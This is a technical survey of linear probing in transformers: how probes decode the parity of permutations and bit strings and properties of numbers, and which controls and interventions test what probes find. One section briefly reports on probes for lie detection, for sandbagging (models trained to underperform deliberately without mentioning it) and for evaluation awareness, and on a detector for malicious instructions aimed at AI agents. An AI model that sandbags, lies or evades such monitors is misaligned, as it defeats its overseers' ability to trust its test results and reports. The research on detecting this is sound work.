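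A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. For three objects, 213 swaps the first two and is odd, while 231 takes two swaps and is even. The final order is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, so finding its parity is the same problem as finding the parity of a 100-bit string with a 1 for each odd rearrangement. The model had much more help in training than one label per string would give, because every sequence came with 100 answers, starting with the answer for a single rearrangement.

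The models learned one of two algorithms, and sometimes only the order of the training data determined which. In the "associative" algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the groups double in length with each layer. An ideal version would have computed the correct order at the first 8 of the 100 positions after three layers, at the first 64 after six and at all 100 after seven. In the "parity-associative" algorithm, the model computes the parity in its early layers and the rest of the answer by combining groups.

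Li and colleagues trained two linear probes at each layer, one for the order of the objects and one for its parity. In both types of model, accuracy for the order rose roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, however, the parity probes succeeded from the early layers on. At about the second layer, a probe for the order of three objects gave the correct order a probability of one third. Each parity includes three of the six possible orders, so we would expect this result if the hidden state revealed only the parity.

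In some associative models, the parity probe failed at every layer, and in others it succeeded only at the last. The low scores are misleading, because these models gave the correct order, which determines its parity. This can happen when the hidden states for odd and even orders alternate in space. Suppose the hidden states for the six orders were at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even corners alternating. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so a linear probe could identify every order. But the odd and even corners have the same average position, so a logistic probe for parity would score 50 percent, and no straight line could classify more than four of the six corners correctly.

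Activation patching showed that the algorithms also differed in what they used. The method copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Li and colleagues took a "clean" sequence and a "corrupted" one that differed only in its first rearrangement. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence, replaced the hidden states in one layer at all positions up to t with those from the clean run, and measured how far the output moved back towards the clean answer. With LD for the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, the measure is

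(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

It is 0 if the replacement has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

In associative models, the number of positions Li and colleagues had to replace grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the doubling groups. Parity-associative models showed the same pattern when the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. When the parities differed, replacing the earlier positions worked only up to about layers 3 to 5. In later layers, it moved the output partly towards the clean answer but left the corrupted parity in place. By then, the parity had reached the final position, which they did not replace.

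The attention heads support this account. In a parity-associative model for three objects, one head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. In associative models, no head did so at more than 3 percent of lengths for three objects or 6 percent for five.

Li and colleagues' experiments show that a transformer can learn to compute and use parity, and that a linear probe can then decode it. They do not show that a language model tracks parity without training on a task that involves it. Generalising from one model is also risky, because Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not.

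### Odd numbers, primes and sizes

It is much easier to decode whether a written number is odd. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters and fitted linear probes to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They used the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Probes on a transformer's embeddings reached 96 for odd against even and 85 for the last digit, or accuracies of 98 and about 87 percent.

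These probes succeed before the model has processed any input. The embedding of 417 is a fixed table entry, so the probe shows that training stored a fact about this token. The probes also worked on numbers that Fu and colleagues left out of probe training, so the embeddings must follow a common pattern. Fu and colleagues also report near-perfect probes for evenness and the last digit in models with up to 671 billion parameters, even for numbers that take several tokens, although the last token alone determines whether such a number is even.

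Fu and colleagues also found that a probe can fail even when the embeddings contain a visible pattern. The embeddings of almost every language model contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but its probes did no better than guessing. Suppose the embedding were a single value, with the even numbers at 0, 10, 20 and so on and the odd numbers at 1, 11, 21 and so on. The class means differ by 1, so the wave is there, but the best threshold classifies only 50.1 percent of 1,000 numbers correctly. For a probe to work well, the difference between the means has to be large compared with the spread within each class.

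*Convergent Evolution* also applies its theorem to the case with no wave, where the class means are equal, and concludes that no linear probe can beat chance. This holds for log loss but not for accuracy, since a linear rule can score 75 percent on XOR even though its two classes have equal means.

*Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (Ryskina and Knight, 2021) is the closest thing to a probe for primality, though it is older and does not involve a transformer. Ryskina and Knight made vectors for whole numbers from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers, and compared them with vectors from ordinary text. For each property, they trained logistic regressions on the numbers from 1 to 1,000, using either the single most predictive coordinate or all coordinates, and tested them on the numbers from 1,001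 to 2,000.

| Vectors | Even: one coordinate | Even: all | Prime: one coordinate | Prime: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| GloVe, ordinary text | 51% | 76% | 87% | 84% |
| FastText, Wikipedia and other text | 51% | 61% | 87% | 62% |
| LSTM, OEIS | 69% | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| LSA, OEIS | 80% | 62% | 87% | 87% |
| FastText, OEIS, whole numbers only | 59% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

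The baseline for primes is high because only 135 of the 1,000 test numbers are prime. No single coordinate beat it, but the full probe on the OEIS FastText vectors classified every number correctly. These vectors have only 100 coordinates, so 1,000 training numbers were enough to estimate the weights well. With the LSA vectors, which record how often each number occurs in each sequence, using one coordinate worked better than using all of them to recognise even numbers. Perhaps the weights learned from numbers below 1,000 did not suit larger ones.

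The probe could have reached 100 percent on primes without anything testing a number for divisors, because FastText gives similar vectors to numbers that appear in similar surroundings, and the OEIS contains many sequences of primes. The numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 were new to the probe, but they were in the data that produced the vectors. A convincing probe for primality would need numbers too long for the model to have seen before, and the composites among them would need to have no small divisors.

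Other studies have tried to recover a number's value. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) probed hidden states for the logarithm of a number. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) disputes that the encoding is linear, because probes built from waves recovered the exact integer from its embedding with very high accuracy. The results may be compatible, since a model could encode a number's approximate size along one direction and its exact digits in waves. A wave of period 2 has one value for even numbers and the opposite value for odd ones, so a linear probe can read parity from it.

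*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested wave-based probes on numbers in ordinary sentences, at every layer of six models. Most of the accuracies below 80 percent came from the first or last layer, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated what these models represent.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared linear probes with models' own answers on which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In seven models with seven or eight billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the question was right for 93.5 to 98.9 percent of pairs, while the models' own answers were right for only 50 to 70 percent.

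The gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' accuracy overstates how much information the models encode but fail to use in their answers. The probes were trained on labelled pairs, while the models saw only one worked example before answering. Two of the models nearly always answered with the second number, apparently because they copied the form of the example. After Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task, the models' answers were right 91.6 percent of the time on average, not far below the probes' average of 96.4 percent. Low accuracy in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that its hidden states lack the information.

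The probe may have done part of the comparison. If the hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by estimating each number's logarithm with a separate probe and comparing the estimates. When the numbers differed by less than about 15 percent, this method was no more accurate than guessing. In four of the seven models, the direct probe was much more accurate on these close pairs, which suggests that these models had made the comparison themselves.

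### Whether the model did the work

A common argument for taking a successful probe seriously is that a linear classifier can compute very little. If an answer requires a long calculation, and a linear probe predicts it correctly for new inputs, the model must have done nearly all of the calculation. Suppose a model is given the product of two large primes, and a probe correctly predicts whether the smaller prime is one more or one less than a multiple of 4. No known method finds this without factoring the product, so the model would have factored it, or come very close, even if it never used the result.

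The argument is sound if three conditions hold. The inputs must be new to both the model and the probe, which was not the case for Ryskina and Knight's primes. The data must not contain an easy substitute for the label, such as the last digit for primes. Finally, the probe's step must be small compared with the whole problem. This last condition is hard to check for parity, because a weighted sum can do much of the computation if the hidden state contains suitable features.

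Linear probes can decode the XOR of two unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, even though this XOR has no obvious use in predicting text. In one experiment, the model was given 3,000 statements about cities, half of them negated. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The label was whether a statement contained "not" or began with "Alice:", but not both. A linear probe on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Other pairs of arbitrary features gave the same result.

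The experimenter then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still read each feature separately, but for the XOR they did no better than the 75 percent that a linear rule can reach from the two features alone. The architecture by itself therefore did not make the XOR readable. An attempt to repeat the finding on another model used the sentiment of product reviews as one of the features. Probes for the separate features scored above 90 percent, but the probe for the XOR reached only 75 percent. Models do not represent every XOR linearly, and nobody has established which XORs they do represent this way.

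One possible explanation is that features interfere with each other slightly. Let a and b be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if not, and suppose that

h = a·u + b·v + ε·ab·w,

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1 and ε is small. The last term is a side effect that appears only when both features are present. A probe with weights u + v − (2/ε)w computes a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the XOR. With ε = 0.01 it needs a weight of −200 on w, so this works only if there is little other variation along w and the penalty on large weights is weak. A tiny accident in the hidden state can then look like a computed feature.

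For long strings, such accidents cannot explain everything. A 20-bit string has about a million different parities, one for each choice of positions. They are all uncorrelated with one another, so weighted sums of 2,048 coordinates and a constant can equal at most 2,049 of them exactly. A probe only has to get the sign right, so probes could decode more than 2,049 parities, but a model of this size cannot represent every parity as a direction. If probes can decode the parity of all 20 bits but not the parities of randomly chosen positions, the model treats the full parity differently from the rest.

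The argument from difficulty can show that a model did some computation, but not that the model needs the result for its task. In the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, the models did not need it.

### Controls for the probe, the model and the text

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, lead to a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

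Suppose a probe is trained to detect evenness in long numbers that each end in one of 1,000 three-digit tokens. If the same tokens occur in the training and test sets, the probe can memorise a label for each one. To check for this, a researcher can assign each token a label by coin toss and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe scores 97 percent and the evenness probe scores 99, the selectivity, which is the difference between the two scores, is only 2 points. Keeping some final tokens out of the training set makes the test harder, because the probe then has to apply a pattern to tokens it has not seen.

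Parity depends only on the number of ones in a string, so the researcher can create random labels for comparison by tossing a coin for each possible number of ones, which takes 21 tosses for 20-bit strings. If probes learn these labels as easily as parity, the hidden state probably contains a detailed record of the number of ones, and the probe computes parity from it. A much higher score for parity would suggest that the model computed parity itself. Some random labelings are easier to learn than others, so the researcher should average over many.

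Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker control. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) did this with a probe that detects malicious instructions on the screens of AI agents. A probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 1.000 on its training data and 0.492 on test data with the real labels. But a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on new examples whether or not the real probe relies on a misleading cue, so the control can't rule one out.

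Probing an untrained copy of the model shows what a probe can get from the architecture and the input alone. Shuffling the trained weights, as in the test on LLaMA-2-13B, is a good alternative to using random ones because it keeps the weights' typical size. If probes on the trained and shuffled models score the same, training added nothing that a linear probe can use. A difference is weaker evidence that the model represents the property itself, because training may have added only features that together determine it, such as the Othello model's separate features for "mine" and "white to move".

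The last baseline is a classifier that uses only surface features of the text. *Excess Separability* recommends using the strongest one a researcher can build, since a weak baseline makes any probe look good. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a four-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.814, while boosted decision trees trained on text features reached 0.778. The confidence interval for the difference, 0.032 to 0.039, excluded zero, but the text features alone accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

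A strong surface classifier for bit strings would use the number of ones, the difference between the halves and the number of changes from 0 to 1. One for numbers would use the last digit, the sum of the digits and the remainders after division by small primes. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computed anything harder than these features.

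### Near-perfect probes that found something else

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 logic puzzles (deduction), 250 science questions (induction) and 250 questions about the best explanation (abduction). At layer 32, the probe classified all of them correctly. But each type came from a different collection, so the probe could have relied on the collection's wording or layout.

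Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about the same as guessing among three types. They conclude that the probe detected only format. The test cannot support such a strong conclusion, because the collection and the type of reasoning always coincide, so removing one removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment shows that the original 100 percent is uninformative, but it does not establish what the model represents.

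Palindrome data whose negatives have one flipped bit pose the same problem, because removing parity from the hidden states would also remove the difference between the classes. Adding negatives with two flipped bits avoids this. More generally, the same program should generate the positive and negative examples in the same format.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a lie-detection probe that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on data where every true answer came from the normal assistant and every false one from a persona instructed to contradict the facts, so the instruction alone gave away the label. A fairer test used the same persona for both kinds of answer. The paper's own probe stayed above 0.9, but another probe that was almost perfect on three other checks fell to 0.171 on one model, which means it usually scored false answers as more truthful than true ones. It may have tracked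 whether an answer followed the instruction, because the persona's false answers were the ones that did.

Some probes lose nearly all their accuracy when the text no longer reveals the label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that a probe for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) had an AUROC of 0.89, but only 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested probes meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested. Those probes responded mainly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and failed on freely written prompts.

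Researchers can sometimes trace which features a probe relies on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that a small set of early-layer features for insulting words largely explained a toxicity probe's confidence. In a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, the feature with the largest weight was active in 87 of 100 prompts, with almost the same strength for positive and negative reviews, and responded to the style of film reviews rather than the opinion. The same tracing could show whether a parity probe depends on one feature or adds up many thresholds on the number of ones.

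### Changing what the probe reads

An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe has found. For a linear probe with the score w·h + b, the smallest change to the hidden state that moves the score to a chosen value r is

Δh = (r − w·h − b) w / ‖w‖².

The earlier example string, 10110101, had a score of 0.4, so the probe classified it as odd. Subtracting 0.8 w/‖w‖² from the string's activation changes the score to −0.4 and the probe's classification to even. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the changed activation. If the model uses this direction for parity, its parity output should also change, while its outputs for other questions, such as whether the last bit is 1, should stay the same.

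*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies this kind of minimal change to probes for intermediate results of an algorithm. The paper first restricts each probe to the directions in which the hidden states vary most, to focus it on features the model is likely to use. This is a sensible precaution against accidental XORs, but in Chiang and Cholak's transformer without layer normalisation it would remove the one coordinate that decides the answer, because parity lies along a direction with almost no variation.

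A large push in any direction can change a model's output, so a change alone does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared pushes along the probe's direction with pushes of the same size in 20 random directions. Pushing the hidden states from one type of reasoning towards another gave 40.0 percent on their measure of recovered accuracy, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for the random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the probe's (p = 0.286), so the result is no evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. With only 20 comparisons, it is also weak evidence that the model does not.

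The interventions on permutation models are more convincing because Li and colleagues could predict a specific error. They expected that replacing the earlier hidden states after the parity had reached the final position would give a partly restored answer with the wrong parity, and it did. A similar experiment for bit strings would copy hidden states from one string to another that differs in a single bit. The model's answer should switch between odd and even, and the layer at which copying the earlier positions no longer changes the answer would show when the model had finished computing parity.
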